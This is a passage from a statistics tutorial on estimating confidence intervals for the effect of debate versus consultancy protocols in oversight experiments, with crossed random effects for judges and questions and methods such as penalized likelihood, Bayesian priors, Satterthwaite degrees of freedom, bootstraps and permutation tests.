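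The bias arose because the simulations started from the same random seed in every condition, and it disappears with separate seeds. The intervals really are too narrow, however. With five countries, the 95% interval contains the true value only about 77% of the time. Maximum likelihood underestimates the variance between groups, and multiplying the standard error by 1.96 ignores the uncertainty in the estimate of that variance. Restricted maximum likelihood, a version that corrects the underestimate, alone raises coverage to about 86%. Using a t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty, alone raises it to about 91%. Both together bring it close to 95%.

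These simulations posed an easier problem than a crossed experiment with correct-or-incorrect judgments. People were nested within countries, with 500 in each, and lme4 offers restricted maximum likelihood only for linear models. The results still show that an interval can be accurate with a small number of groups, provided the method accounts for what the data leave uncertain.

Bryan and Jenkins also simulated linear and logistic models with many people in each of a few countries. The models estimated the effects of individual characteristics reliably, but their intervals for the effects of country characteristics were too narrow. The protocol varies within each judge, so its effect would be like that of an individual characteristic if debate helped every judge equally. When judges differ in how much debate helps them, the average effect depends on a small sample of judge effects, and its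 interval has the same weakness as one for a country characteristic.

### What to try, and in what order

*isSingular* lists several ways to deal with singular fits, from simplifying the model to a full Bayesian analysis, and adds that statisticians have not reached a consensus. For a comparison of two protocols, it makes sense to start with steps that leave the model unchanged and to give up the claim about new judges last.

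**Data and optimizer checks.** Researchers should first make sure that every judge and question has a unique label, that no judgment appears twice, and that the protocol is coded as ½ and −½. If R warns that the model failed to converge, they can refit it with another optimizer, for instance with `control = glmerControl(optimizer = "bobyqa")`. If several optimizers reach the same likelihood and nearly the same estimates, the warning was probably a false alarm. Changing the optimizer seldom removes a singular fit, because a variance of zero often does give the highest likelihood.

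**Drop the correlations between slopes and intercepts.** In R, a double bar does this:

```r
glmer(correct ~ debate + (1 + debate || judge) + (1 + debate || question),
      family = binomial, data = d)
```

The simpler model can also show which effect the data fail to support. Bates and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, and Harmel (2020) asked why on a mailing list, in *Drop the correlation bet. random effects to find those with small variance*. A missing dimension can appear as a correlation of ±1 between two effects whose variances are both well above zero, but if the model omits the correlation, it has to appear as a variance near zero.

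Setting the correlation between judges' intercepts and slopes to zero assumes that strong and weak judges gain equally from debate on average, as measured in log-odds. In a balanced design, this assumption hardly affects the interval, because the variance formula doesn't include the correlation. But the coding of the protocols affects what the assumption implies. With the codes ½ and −½, a correlation of zero implies that judges vary equally under both protocols. With 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, it implies that they vary more under debate, whereas Khan and colleagues saw more spread under consultancy.

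*A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) proposes multiplying the likelihood by a function that is zero when the standard deviation is zero, so the estimate can never be exactly zero. By default, the function is proportional to the standard deviation, and where maximum likelihood would give zero, the new estimate is about one standard error above zero. The penalty has less effect as the number of groups grows. The R package blme fits such models.

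Suppose the five judges have an average protocol effect of 10 points, and their measured effects have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, the amount expected from noise alone. Maximum likelihood estimates the slope variance as zero. The penalty raises the estimated slope standard deviation to 6.2 points and widens the interval on the protocol effect from 1.9–18.1 points to 0.3–19.7 points. The method is quick, but it still calculates the interval as if the estimated standard deviation were certain.

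**A Bayesian analysis** starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and combines it with the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. It averages over all plausible standard deviations instead of choosing one, so the result doesn't depend on a single variance estimate that could be zero. The analyst has to choose the prior, however, and that choice matters when there are few judges.

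If the noise is known and normal, and every average protocol effect is equally plausible beforehand, the posterior for the judge-slope standard deviation $\tau_J$ is

$$p(\tau_J\mid\text{data})\propto p(\tau_J)\,(\tau_J^2+v)^{-(J-1)/2}\exp\left(-\frac{S}{2(\tau_J^2+v)}\right)$$

where $p(\tau_J)$ is the prior, $v$ is the variance of the noise in each judge's measured effect, and $S$ is the sum of the squared deviations of the $J$ measured effects from their average. In the example with five judges, $v$ is 60 squared points and $S$ is 240. The table compares three priors with the two likelihood methods. A half-normal prior is the right-hand half of a normal curve centred on zero, and its scale is the standard deviation of the full curve.

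| Method | Slope standard deviation | 95% interval for the protocol effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 1.9 to 18.1 points |
| Penalized likelihood | 6.2 points | 0.3 to 19.7 points |
| Half-normal prior, scale 5 points | 3.0 points (median) | 1.1 to 18.9 points |
| Half-normal prior, scale 10 points | 4.4 points (median) | 0.0 to 20.0 points |
| Flat prior | 6.1 points (median) | −2.6 to 22.6 points |

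The penalized estimate nearly equals the median under the flat prior, which Chung and colleagues found is generally the case. But the flat prior gives a much wider interval, because it allows for the possibility that judges differ by 20 points or more, which data from only five judges can't rule out.

In a 2006 article, Gelman recommended starting with a flat prior on the standard deviation. When there are too few groups to rule out very large values, he suggested a half-t distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off slowly. Such a prior is weakly informative if it rules out absurd values but barely favors one plausible value over another. The R package brms defaults to a half-t with a scale of at least 2.5, which is wide for a logistic model, where a change of 2.5 in log-odds takes a judge from 80% accuracy to 25%. With five judges, that default is therefore close to a flat prior. Near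 80% accuracy, a slope standard deviation of 10 percentage points corresponds to about 0.6 in log-odds, so a scale between 0.5 and 1 seems more reasonable for protocols that are meant to help. Researchers should choose the prior before they see the results and also report the interval under a wider one.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) shows how much a Bayesian refit can change. It combined 890 results from eight studies in which language models graded children's short answers to the same ten questions. The outcome was agreement with human graders, a continuous measure. The most complex model let the difficulty of every question vary across studies, language models and training methods. Each grouping needs ten variances and 45 correlations, for 165 parameters in total, and there are only eight studies.

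Hardy refitted this model in brms to avoid "overconfidence from boundary estimates". One predictor was how well human graders agreed on a question. The 95% interval for its coefficient widened fivefold, from [−0.07, 0.04] to [−0.27, 0.28]. The interval for questions that test reading comprehension widened from [−0.26, −0.21] to [−0.37, −0.03]. Both predictors describe questions, and with only ten questions the original intervals were implausibly narrow. Hardy's simpler models, which had an ordinary random intercept for questions, had already given intervals about as wide as the Bayesian ones. The complex model had dropped that intercept, so variance estimates of zero may not account for the whole difference.

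The refit also changed the estimate for GPT-style models, which scored 0.14 lower than others in the maximum-likelihood version (with an interval that included zero) and 0.37 lower in the Bayesian version (with an interval from −0.58 to −0.14). Hardy gives the 0.37 figure in his abstract. When two fits of the same model differ this much, a paper should report both. Hardy advises readers to rely only on the direction of the coefficients.

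**Treat the judges as fixed.** If there are only three or four judges, or if no prior seems defensible, researchers can give each judge her own coefficients and keep the random effects for questions:

```r
contrasts(d$judge) <- contr.sum(nlevels(d$judge))
glmer(correct ~ debate * judge + (1 + debate | question),
      family = binomial, data = d)
```

The first line makes the coefficient for `debate` the plain average of the judges' protocol effects. The model doesn't estimate a variance for judges, so it can't estimate that variance as zero. In the example, the interval is again about 1.9 to 18.1 points, but here it supports the claim that debate helped these five people on questions like these, not that it helps judges in general. Very accurate judges may also cause problems, because a judge who is right in every debate has an infinite coefficient.

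### Dropping the slope after a test

Tests of whether judge slopes improve the model are unreliable even with ten judges, yet many researchers would run one after a singular fit and remove the slopes if the result is not significant. With five judges and a true slope standard deviation of 10 points, such a test would fail to detect the slopes more than half the time at the 5% level. The usual likelihood-ratio test has even less power. Its p-values are too large because they are calculated as if the variance estimate could fall on either side of zero, when a variance can't be negative.

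Removing the slopes narrows the interval just as a slope variance of zero does, and the test leads researchers to remove them most often when they have the fewest judges. Researchers who would rather not estimate the slope variance can treat the judges as fixed. This gives practically the same interval as removing the slopes, and makes clear that the interval applies only to the judges they tested.

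## From the fitted model to a confidence interval

For a logistic mixed model, R prints each coefficient with a standard error and a p-value. To get a confidence interval for the protocol effect, researchers have to account for the uncertainty in variances estimated from a handful of judges and convert the difference in log-odds to a difference in accuracy.

### Wald intervals

The simplest method is the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The software calculates the standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharp peak means other values fit much worse, so the standard error is small. In the running example, a protocol effect of 0.76 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.35 gives an interval from 0.07 to 1.45.

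This calculation assumes that the log-likelihood is a symmetric parabola and that the estimated variances are exact. The first assumption fails when accuracy under one protocol is close to 100%. Suppose 75 of 100 independent judgments are correct in consultancy. The protocol effect is 3.8 standard errors from zero if 97 of 100 are correct in debate, but only 3.4 if 99 are correct, because the standard error grows faster than the estimate. Statisticians call this the Hauck-Donner effect.

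*glmmFAQ*, a guide to mixed models in R by Ben Bolker and colleagues, ranks the Wald test last among methods for testing a single coefficient. *Mixed Models*, a guide from the SSCC at the University of Wisconsin, advises against Wald tests for generalized models, which include logistic models.

### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood interval uses the actual shape of the log-likelihood instead of approximating it with a parabola. The software fixes the protocol effect at a candidate value, refits everything else, and records the log-likelihood. It repeats this for many candidates and keeps those whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. The interval can therefore extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other. It also allows for some of the uncertainty in the variances, because each refit re-estimates them. When a candidate is far from the estimate, the refitted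 model attributes more of the variation in the data to differences among judges, which makes the candidate less implausible.

The cutoff of 1.92 is still a large-sample approximation. The simplest case to calculate is one in which each judge decides so many questions that researchers know her protocol effect exactly. If these effects are normally distributed and the software uses maximum likelihood, nominal 95% intervals contain the true average effect this often:

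| Judges | Wald interval | Profile likelihood interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% |

*Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models* (2025) describes the same pattern for studies instead of judges. Profile intervals are more reliable than those based on the normal distribution, but with five studies they may still miss the intended 95% coverage. The paper applies a Bartlett correction, which rescales the likelihood statistic so that the cutoff is more accurate in small samples. The correction is for a single grouping and would have to be extended to handle crossed judges and questions.

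### Counting degrees of freedom

Another remedy is to keep the standard error and replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom. An ordinary regression on 800 independent rows would have about 800, but the running example has far fewer because most of the uncertainty comes from ten judges.

The Satterthwaite approximation finds a number of degrees of freedom for a standard error that combines several sources. In the running example there are three squared standard errors, which follow from the variance formula for random slopes:

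| Calculated from | Squared standard error | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the protocol effect across judges | 0.0010 + 0.0006 = 0.0016 | 9 |
| Scatter of the protocol effect across questions | 0.0005 + 0.0006 = 0.0011 | 79 |
| Noise alone | 0.0006 | 9 × 79 = 711 |

As with min F′, adding the judge and question rows counts the noise twice. Subtracting it once gives 0.0016 + 0.0011 − 0.0006 = 0.0021, the variance behind the standard error of 4.6 points. The degrees of freedom are the square of this total, divided by the sum of each squared row over its own degrees of freedom:

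$$\nu=\frac{0.0021^2}{\dfrac{0.0016^2}{9}+\dfrac{0.0011^2}{79}+\dfrac{0.0006^2}{711}}\approx 15$$

With 15 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.13, so the margin of error is 2.13 × 4.6 = 9.8 points. The 95% interval for the protocol effect is therefore 0.2 to 19.8 points instead of 1.0 to 19.0.

Even this slightly overstates the degrees of freedom. Judges 1 to 5 and judges 6 to 10 decided opposite halves of the questions under debate, so a difference between the two groups could be due to one half being harder. Accounting for this leaves eight degrees of freedom for judges instead of nine, which gives about 13 overall and an interval from 0.1 to 19.9.

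Increasing the number of questions to 800 with the same ten judges lowers the standard error to 3.3 points. It also lowers the degrees of freedom to about ten, because nearly all of the standard error now comes from the judges. The interval is then 2.6 to 17.4 points, compared with 3.5 to 16.5 if researchers use the normal multiplier of 1.96.

The usual standard error ignores the uncertainty in the estimated variances. The Kenward-Roger method enlarges the standard error to account for this uncertainty, then finds the degrees of freedom. For a single coefficient, the degrees of freedom are the same as Satterthwaite's, as Li and Redden (2015) explain in *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model*. The enlargement matters mainly in unbalanced experiments, where the variances determine how much weight each judgment gets.

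The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods both work well for crossed linear models. In simulations with the data generator from Barr and colleagues and no true effect, tests that used 1.96 as the cutoff gave false positives in up to 8% of experiments. With 12 subjects, their false positive rate was about the same whether there were 12 items or 60. Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger, combined with restricted maximum likelihood, kept the rate at about 5% even with 12 subjects.

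### Why the corrections don't carry over to logistic models

In a linear model with normal noise and a balanced design, each squared standard error in the table follows a known distribution, and the formula combines them. In a logistic model, the variance of a judgment depends on the coefficients and is not a separate quantity. The estimated protocol effect is also not exactly normal in a small sample, and a t distribution doesn't correct for that. The Kenward-Roger method needs restricted maximum likelihood, which `glmer` does not offer.

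Another R package, glmmTMB, will calculate both corrections for a logistic mixed model, which is a type of generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Its help page, *compute denominator degrees-of-freedom approximations* (2026), says the theory is well understood only for models with normal outcomes and warns, "Use at your own risk for GLMMs!" SAS's *The GLIMMIX Procedure* (2022) also cautions that nobody has extensively investigated how the Satterthwaite method performs in small samples for the various models that procedure fits.

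The available simulations disagree. Li and Redden simulated medical trials with a yes-or-no outcome and 10, 20 or 30 clusters, such as clinics, each assigned to one treatment. Both corrections were very conservative with fewer than 30 clusters. According to *glmmFAQ*, the statistician Walter Stroup found that Kenward-Roger controls false positives well in binomial models if the software fits them by pseudo-likelihood, an older method. Neither result comes from a design with crossed judges and questions.

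Li and Redden recommend a simpler rule, setting the degrees of freedom to the number of clusters minus two, which kept false positives near 5% with as few as ten clusters. Thompson (2022) recommends a similar rule for trials with up to 30 clusters. Li and Redden's rule suits an oversight experiment in which each judge works under only one protocol. With ten judges, it gives eight degrees of freedom and widens the interval calculated earlier for that design from (−1.7, 21.7) to (−3.7, 23.7) points.

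The rule does not suit the running example. It belongs to the "between-within" method, which assigns the within-cluster degrees of freedom to any effect that varies within a cluster. Every judge works under both protocols, so the method would give the protocol effect hundreds of degrees of freedom, as if debate helped all judges equally.

### Parametric bootstrap

A parametric bootstrap replaces the formulas with simulated experiments:

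1. Draw new judge and question effects from the fitted normal distributions.
2. Simulate a correct or incorrect outcome for each of the 800 rows.
3. Fit the same model to the simulated data and record the protocol effect.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded effects.

lme4's *Getting p-values for fitted models* lists several methods and marks which ones support logistic models and which ones correct for a small number of groups. The parametric bootstrap is the only interval method with both marks.

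The four steps above don't provide that correction. They produce a percentile interval, lme4's default, whose width depends on the estimated variances just as a Wald interval's does. In the simple case where researchers know each judge's effect exactly, both intervals cover the true value only 85% of the time with five judges.

A bootstrap-t interval solves this problem. For each simulated experiment, researchers also record the standard error and calculate how many standard errors the simulated estimate is from the value used in the simulation. The percentiles of these ratios replace −1.96 and 1.96. Since the ratios vary more when there are few judges, the interval widens by the right amount in the simple case. lme4 has no built-in option for it, but a few lines of R are enough:

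```r
stat <- function(m) c(fixef(m)["debate"],
                      sqrt(vcov(m)["debate", "debate"]))
b <- bootMer(fit, stat, nsim = 2000)
ratio <- (b$t[, 1] - b$t0[1]) / b$t[, 2]
b$t0[1] - quantile(ratio, c(0.975, 0.025), na.rm = TRUE) * b$t0[2]
```

A bootstrap still depends on the fitted model. If the software estimated the variance of the judge slopes as zero, every simulated panel consists of judges who gain equally from debate, and the interval is too narrow whichever percentiles researchers use.

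mixeff's *Inference Where Standard Mixed-Model p-values Break Down*, the guide to an R package for linear mixed models, describes how the package handles singular fits. It refuses to calculate the Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger corrections, because the derivatives they need may not exist when a variance is zero. It labels the Wald result as having low reliability and offers a parametric bootstrap. The bootstrap is the best of these options, and researchers can simulate with a plausible slope variance instead of zero to see how much the interval changes.

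The same guide distinguishes a bootstrap interval from a bootstrap test. For the interval, the software simulates from the full fitted model. For the test's p-value, it simulates experiments with no protocol effect and counts how often they give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Researchers shouldn't derive one from the other. They should also report how many simulated fits failed or were singular.

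### Bayesian credible intervals

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior distribution. The software draws thousands of sets of parameters from that distribution, each with its own protocol effect, variances and correlations. The interval therefore allows for uncertainty in the variances without a degrees-of-freedom calculation, in both logistic and linear models.

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model and the prior, but such intervals need not contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With few judges, they depend heavily on the prior. The sampler can fail, so researchers should check that several independent runs agree.

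For a logistic model with around ten judges, a bootstrap-t interval or a Bayesian interval with a stated prior is the best choice. If the fit is singular, only the Bayesian interval allows for differences that the data could not measure.

### From log-odds to percentage points

A log-odds value $x$ corresponds to an accuracy of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Researchers should convert the ends of the confidence interval, not the standard error. If the log-odds in debate are 1.8 with a standard error of 0.4, the interval from 1.02 to 2.58 becomes 73% to 93%, which is not symmetric around the estimate of 86%.

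The 86% is the accuracy of an average judge on an average question, whose random effects are both zero. The average accuracy over all judges and questions is lower. To get it, researchers first divide the log-odds by a factor that depends on $V$, the total variance of the random effects:

$$x_{\text{averaged}}\approx\frac{x}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,V}}$$

If $V$ is 1.5, the factor is 1.23, and dividing 1.8 by it gives 1.46, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 81%. In the random-intercept version of the running example, $V$ is 1.25, and the protocol effect of 0.76 becomes 0.64, the same value as in the logistic regression without random effects.

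With random slopes and the protocol coded as ½ and −½, the total variance under debate is

$$V_{\text{debate}}=\sigma_J^2+\rho_J\sigma_J\tau_J+\frac{\tau_J^2}{4}+\sigma_Q^2+\rho_Q\sigma_Q\tau_Q+\frac{\tau_Q^2}{4}$$

where $\rho_J$ and $\rho_Q$ are the correlations between intercepts and slopes. For consultancy, the two terms with correlations have minus signs.

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, tested what happens when researchers skip this step. They fitted models to patients from 20 simulated medical centres and predicted outcomes for patients in other centres. When the variance of the random effects was about 1.4, setting the effects to zero made the predictions too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.79 (1 is ideal). Averaging over the random effects raised the slope to 0.98, and the approximation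 gave 0.96.

*Use of a health information exchange system* illustrates the difficulty. It fitted a logistic model with crossed effects for patients and emergency departments, reported odds ratios, and cautioned that effects averaged over a population are generally smaller than the model's coefficients. They are smaller in log-odds, but not always in percentage points. If $V$ is 1.5 and a protocol raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.8 for the average judge on the average question, the gain is 19 points for that judge and question and 16 points across the population. If the protocol instead raises the log-odds from 1.8 to 2.8, the gains are 8 and 9 points respectively, because the population includes harder questions with more room for improvement.

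A developer needs the averaged difference to know how many more judgments will be correct. The effect for the average pair does not describe any particular judge or question.

### An interval for the averaged difference

The averaged difference depends on the coefficients and all the variances, so its interval has to allow for uncertainty in each of them. Researchers can calculate it by simulation:

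1. Simulate and refit the experiment as in the parametric bootstrap, or take one draw from a Bayesian posterior.
2. Use the resulting coefficients and variances to calculate average accuracy under each protocol, over the whole distribution of judge and question effects.
3. Subtract the accuracy in consultancy from the accuracy in debate.
4. Repeat these steps a few thousand times and calculate an interval from the differences.

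The function below does the second and third steps for a model that includes the correlations between intercepts and slopes:

```r
avg_diff <- function(m) {
  accuracy <- function(code) {
    h <- c(1, code)
    V <- sum(sapply(VarCorr(m), function(S) t(h) %*% S %*% h))
    mean(plogis(sum(fixef(m) * h) + sqrt(V) * qnorm(ppoints(1000))))
  }
  accuracy(0.5) - accuracy(-0.5)
}
b <- bootMer(fit, avg_diff, nsim = 2000)
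```

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of Bayesian draws give the 95% interval directly, but percentiles of bootstrap results from ten judges give an interval that is too narrow. For the bootstrap, a reasonable approximation is to use the standard deviation of the simulated differences as the standard error and multiply it by 2.13, the t value for 15 degrees of freedom, to get the margin on each side of the estimate. In a balanced experiment, the averaged difference should be close to the raw difference in accuracy. If it isn't, the code probably has an error or the model fits poorly.

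### The range of effects for a new judge

The interval from 0.2 to 19.8 points is for the average protocol effect. It does not describe how much debate would help the next judge a laboratory hires. Her effect differs from the average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average itself is uncertain, so the variance of the prediction is

$$\tau_J^2+\mathrm{Var}(D)=0.0100+0.0021=0.0121$$

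The square root is 11 points. Going 1.96 times that far to either side of 10 gives a range of −11.6 to 31.6 points. *glmmFAQ* takes this approach, adding the variance of the random effects, but warns that its recipes ignore the uncertainty in that variance.

With ten judges, that uncertainty is large. *Inference of Random Effects for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2021) found that conventional 95% intervals for random-effect variances contained the true value only 82% to 87% of the time in simulated data with ten groups. Applying the Satterthwaite formula to the sum above gives about four degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.7, so the range for a new judge is roughly −20 to 40 points.

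More judges would narrow the interval for the average effect much more than the range for a new judge. With 100 judges, the interval for the average effect would be 5 to 15 points, but the range for a new judge would still be about −10 to 30. Debate could then be clearly better on average and still make some judges less accurate. The average matters most if a laboratory pools the decisions of many judges, but if one person makes each decision alone, the range shows how much accuracy that person might lose.

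### What to report

Readers can only check an interval if they know the design and the model behind it. A report on an oversight experiment should state:

- The number of judges, questions and judgments, and how many judgments each judge made under each protocol.
- Who judged what. This includes whether judges and questions appeared under both protocols, how the researchers assigned them, and whether several judges read the same transcript.
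- The model formula, the coding of the protocol and the software version.
- The standard deviation of every random effect, including any that the software estimated as zero, and the correlations.
- Any warnings about convergence or singular fits, and every change the researchers made to the model in response.
- The interval method, with its degrees of freedom, number of simulations or prior.
- The protocol effect in percentage points with its interval, next to the raw accuracies. The report should specify whether the effect is for an average judge on an average question or averaged over both, and give the range for a new judge separately.

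## Other methods that allow for both judges and questions

Researchers can also use the raw difference in accuracy as the estimate, 10 points in the running example, and find its standard error with simpler methods. These methods don't assume normally distributed skill or difficulty, and their results are already in percentage points. But some leave out variation among either the judges or the questions, and others need more than ten judges to work well.

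### A paired t-test on the judges

The simplest method is the by-judge test, F1. With two protocols, it is a paired t-test comparing each judge's accuracy in debate and in consultancy. Ten judges give nine degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side of the estimated difference.

With the standard deviations assumed for the running example, the squared standard error is about 0.0017. Judge slopes contribute 0.0010 of this, noise contributes 0.0006, and the small remainder arises because the two panels debated different halves of the questions. The standard error is 4.2 points, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 19.4 points.

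This test works well with few judges, but it does not account for the question slopes, because questions that happen to suit debate raise every judge's difference alike. If debate had no advantage on average, the test would still find a significant difference in about 7% of experiments like the running example, and in about 31% with 100 judges and the same 80 questions. The paired t-test is therefore most useful with few judges and many questions.

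### Two-way cluster-robust standard errors

Economists have the same problem when, for example, each worker belongs to both an industry and an occupation. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, proposed a variance formula for such data. For judges and questions it is

$$V = V_{\text{judge}} + V_{\text{question}} - V_{\text{judge}\,\cap\,\text{question}}$$

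Each term allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, which is a group of related rows, but none between clusters. In the running example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtract the average accuracy under the protocol from each outcome, which gives 800 residuals.
2. For each judge, add up the debate residuals and subtract the consultancy residuals. Square the ten results, add them and divide by $400^2$, because there are 400 judgments under each protocol. This gives $V_{\text{judge}}$.
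3. Do the same for each question to get $V_{\text{question}}$.
4. Do the same for each judge-question pair. With one judgment per pair, this only involves squaring the individual residuals, and the result is the binomial variance.
5. Add the first two variances and subtract the third, because the first two both include every squared residual.

The R packages sandwich and lmtest do all of this:

```r
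fit <- lm(correct ~ debate, data = d)
coefci(fit, vcov. = vcovCL(fit, cluster = ~ judge + question), df = 9)
```

With the usual small-sample corrections, the running example gives a variance of about $0.0017 + 0.0011 - 0.0008 = 0.0020$. The standard error is therefore 4.5 points, close to the 4.6 points from the model with both slopes. The judge term is the squared standard error from the paired t-test, so the formula adds the variation between questions that the t-test leaves out.

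The formula is reliable only when there are many judges and many questions. With ten judges, the judge term comes from ten squared sums, and in 95% of experiments it will be somewhere between 0.3 and 2.1 times its correct value. Cameron and colleagues simulated data with two groupings and tested two coefficients, using either 1.96 as the cutoff or a t value based on the smaller number of clusters. Their false-positive rates, which should be 5%, were as follows:

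| Clusters in each grouping | Cutoff of 1.96 | Cutoff from the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 18.4% and 16.5% | 14.5% and 12.9% |
| 10 and 100 | 11.3% and 10.0% | 7.3% and 6.8% |
| 100 and 100 | 6.4% and 6.9% | 6.0% and 6.4% |

The running example is closest to the second row, but these rates are only a rough guide, because the simulated predictors varied partly from cluster to cluster, while every judge in the example splits her work evenly between the protocols. The t value for nine degrees of freedom gives an interval of −0.2 to 20.2 points for the protocol effect.

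Because of the subtraction, the formula can give a negative variance. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (2008), the economists reported that this is rare and happens mainly when there are very few clusters and one of the groupings doesn't matter. They suggested using the larger of the two one-way standard errors instead.

Clustering changes only the standard error, so it doesn't correct the estimate in an unbalanced design.

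### Resampling judges and questions separately

An ordinary bootstrap draws 800 rows from the table with replacement, recalculates the protocol effect and repeats this many times. It reproduces the binomial standard error of 2.8 points, because it treats every row as independent. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed a version that draws judges and questions instead:

1. Draw ten judges from the ten with replacement. On average, three or four judges are missing from a draw, and others appear more than once.
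2. Draw 80 questions in the same way.
3. Keep each judgment as often as its judge and question together require. If judge 4 comes up twice and question 17 three times, her judgment on that question appears six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates this rule with participants and words.
4. Calculate the protocol effect from the resulting table.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

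Owen had much larger tables in mind, such as a set of 100 million film ratings from Netflix customers. In that set, Sunday ratings were on average 0.02 points higher than Tuesday ratings. When he resampled customers and films separately, the difference was about eight times its standard deviation, so he concluded that it was real.

The method tends to overstate the variance because it counts the noise three times. A lucky guess raises the judge's average and the question's average, and it is also one of the rows that the bootstrap repeats or leaves out. Owen's formula implies that the bootstrap variance is roughly

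$$V_{\text{judge}} + V_{\text{question}} + V_{\text{judge}\,\cap\,\text{question}}$$

which differs from the economists' formula only in the sign of the last term. In the running example the three terms add up to 0.0036, but the bootstrap doesn't apply the small-sample corrections, so it gives about 0.0033. The standard error is then 5.8 points and the interval is −1.3 to 21.3 points. Owen describes the overstatement as mild, which is true for films with thousands of ratings each. With only ten judgments per question, noise is a large part of the total, and the bootstrap variance is more than 50% too high.

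With few judges and many questions, the bootstrap interval can instead be too narrow. If the ten judges decided 800 questions, there would be little noise left to overcount, and the interval would be 3.4 to 16.6 points, compared with 2.6 to 17.4 for the interval based on the t distribution. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid as the number of clusters grows, but this doesn't guarantee that it is valid with only ten judges.

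Better resampling would not fully solve the problem, because McCullagh (2000) proved in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data, even for a simple average over a complete table. His proof doesn't apply to methods that estimate the variance with a formula. Owen points out that researchers could subtract twice the variance of the ordinary bootstrap, but this gives the economists' formula again, which sometimes produces negative variances. He suggests that a distribution that is slightly too wide may be preferable.

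*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) replaces the draws with random weights. Each judge and each question gets a weight, and each judgment is weighted by the product of the two. If all the weights are positive, no judge drops out completely, which helps when the panel is small.

### Permuting the protocol labels

In a permutation test, researchers assume that the protocol made no difference to any judgment. Judge 4 would then have given the same answer to question 17 in consultancy as she did in debate. If the researchers in the running example chose the panels and the halves at random, they can test this assumption as follows:

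1. Redraw which five judges form the first panel and which 40 questions form the first half.
2. Relabel the 800 judgments as debate or consultancy to match, without changing any outcome.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the new labels.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of relabelings that give a difference of at least 10 points in either direction.

The relabeling has to match how the experiment assigned conditions. *Extensions Of The Concept Of Exchangeability And Their Applications* (Good, 2002) explains that permutation tests rely on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the observations doesn't change their joint distribution when the null hypothesis is true. If five judges had worked only under debate and five only under consultancy, researchers would have to relabel whole judges, which allows only 252 arrangements. Shuffling the 800 labels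 freely would ignore the differences between judges and could make the p-value far too small.

The test is valid even for very small panels, but a significant result shows only that the protocol changed at least some of the judgments in the experiment. Each repetition changes the labels but keeps the same judges and questions. In the running example, the relabeled differences have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, as small as the standard error from the random-intercept model. If researchers applied the result to new judges and questions, false positives would be about as common as with that model.

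Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, similarly distinguishes radiology imaging methods that are identical from those that are only equally accurate on average. The latter may each work better for different readers or patients.

Researchers can treat the judges as a sample by randomly flipping the sign of each judge's difference in accuracy. This is a permutation version of the paired t-test, and it also omits the question slopes. It assumes that, if debate has no average effect, judges' differences are spread symmetrically around zero. With five judges there are only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 6%, and the result can never be significant at the 5% level.

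### Radiology reader studies

Radiology researchers often have to work with small panels of radiologists, called readers. In a typical study, the readers interpret the same cases under two imaging methods, and the researchers want to know which method would be better for other readers and other patients. The imaging methods correspond to protocols, the readers to judges and the cases to questions.

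The usual outcome is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion rating to a randomly chosen diseased case than to a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC describes a whole set of cases, so there is no value for each case to put in a crossed model. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz solved this problem in 1992 with jackknife pseudovalues. Researchers calculate a reader's AUC from all $n$ cases, recalculate it without case $k$, and combine the two:

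$$\text{pseudovalue}_k = n\hat\theta - (n-1)\hat\theta_{(-k)}$$

The dental study *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* did this for each of its 56 cases, then treated readers and cases as crossed random effects.

Computing pseudovalues is unnecessary for judge accuracy because they equal the original outcomes, coded 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Suppose a judge is right in 34 of 40 debates. If we remove one correct judgment, she is right in 33 of 39, so the pseudovalue is $34 - 33 = 1$. If we remove an incorrect one instead, she is right in 34 of 39, and the pseudovalue is $34 - 34 = 0$. The method is therefore a linear crossed model of correct and incorrect judgments.

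Obuchowski and Rockette published a different approach in 1995, which uses only one accuracy figure per reader and imaging method. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* gives their model as

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

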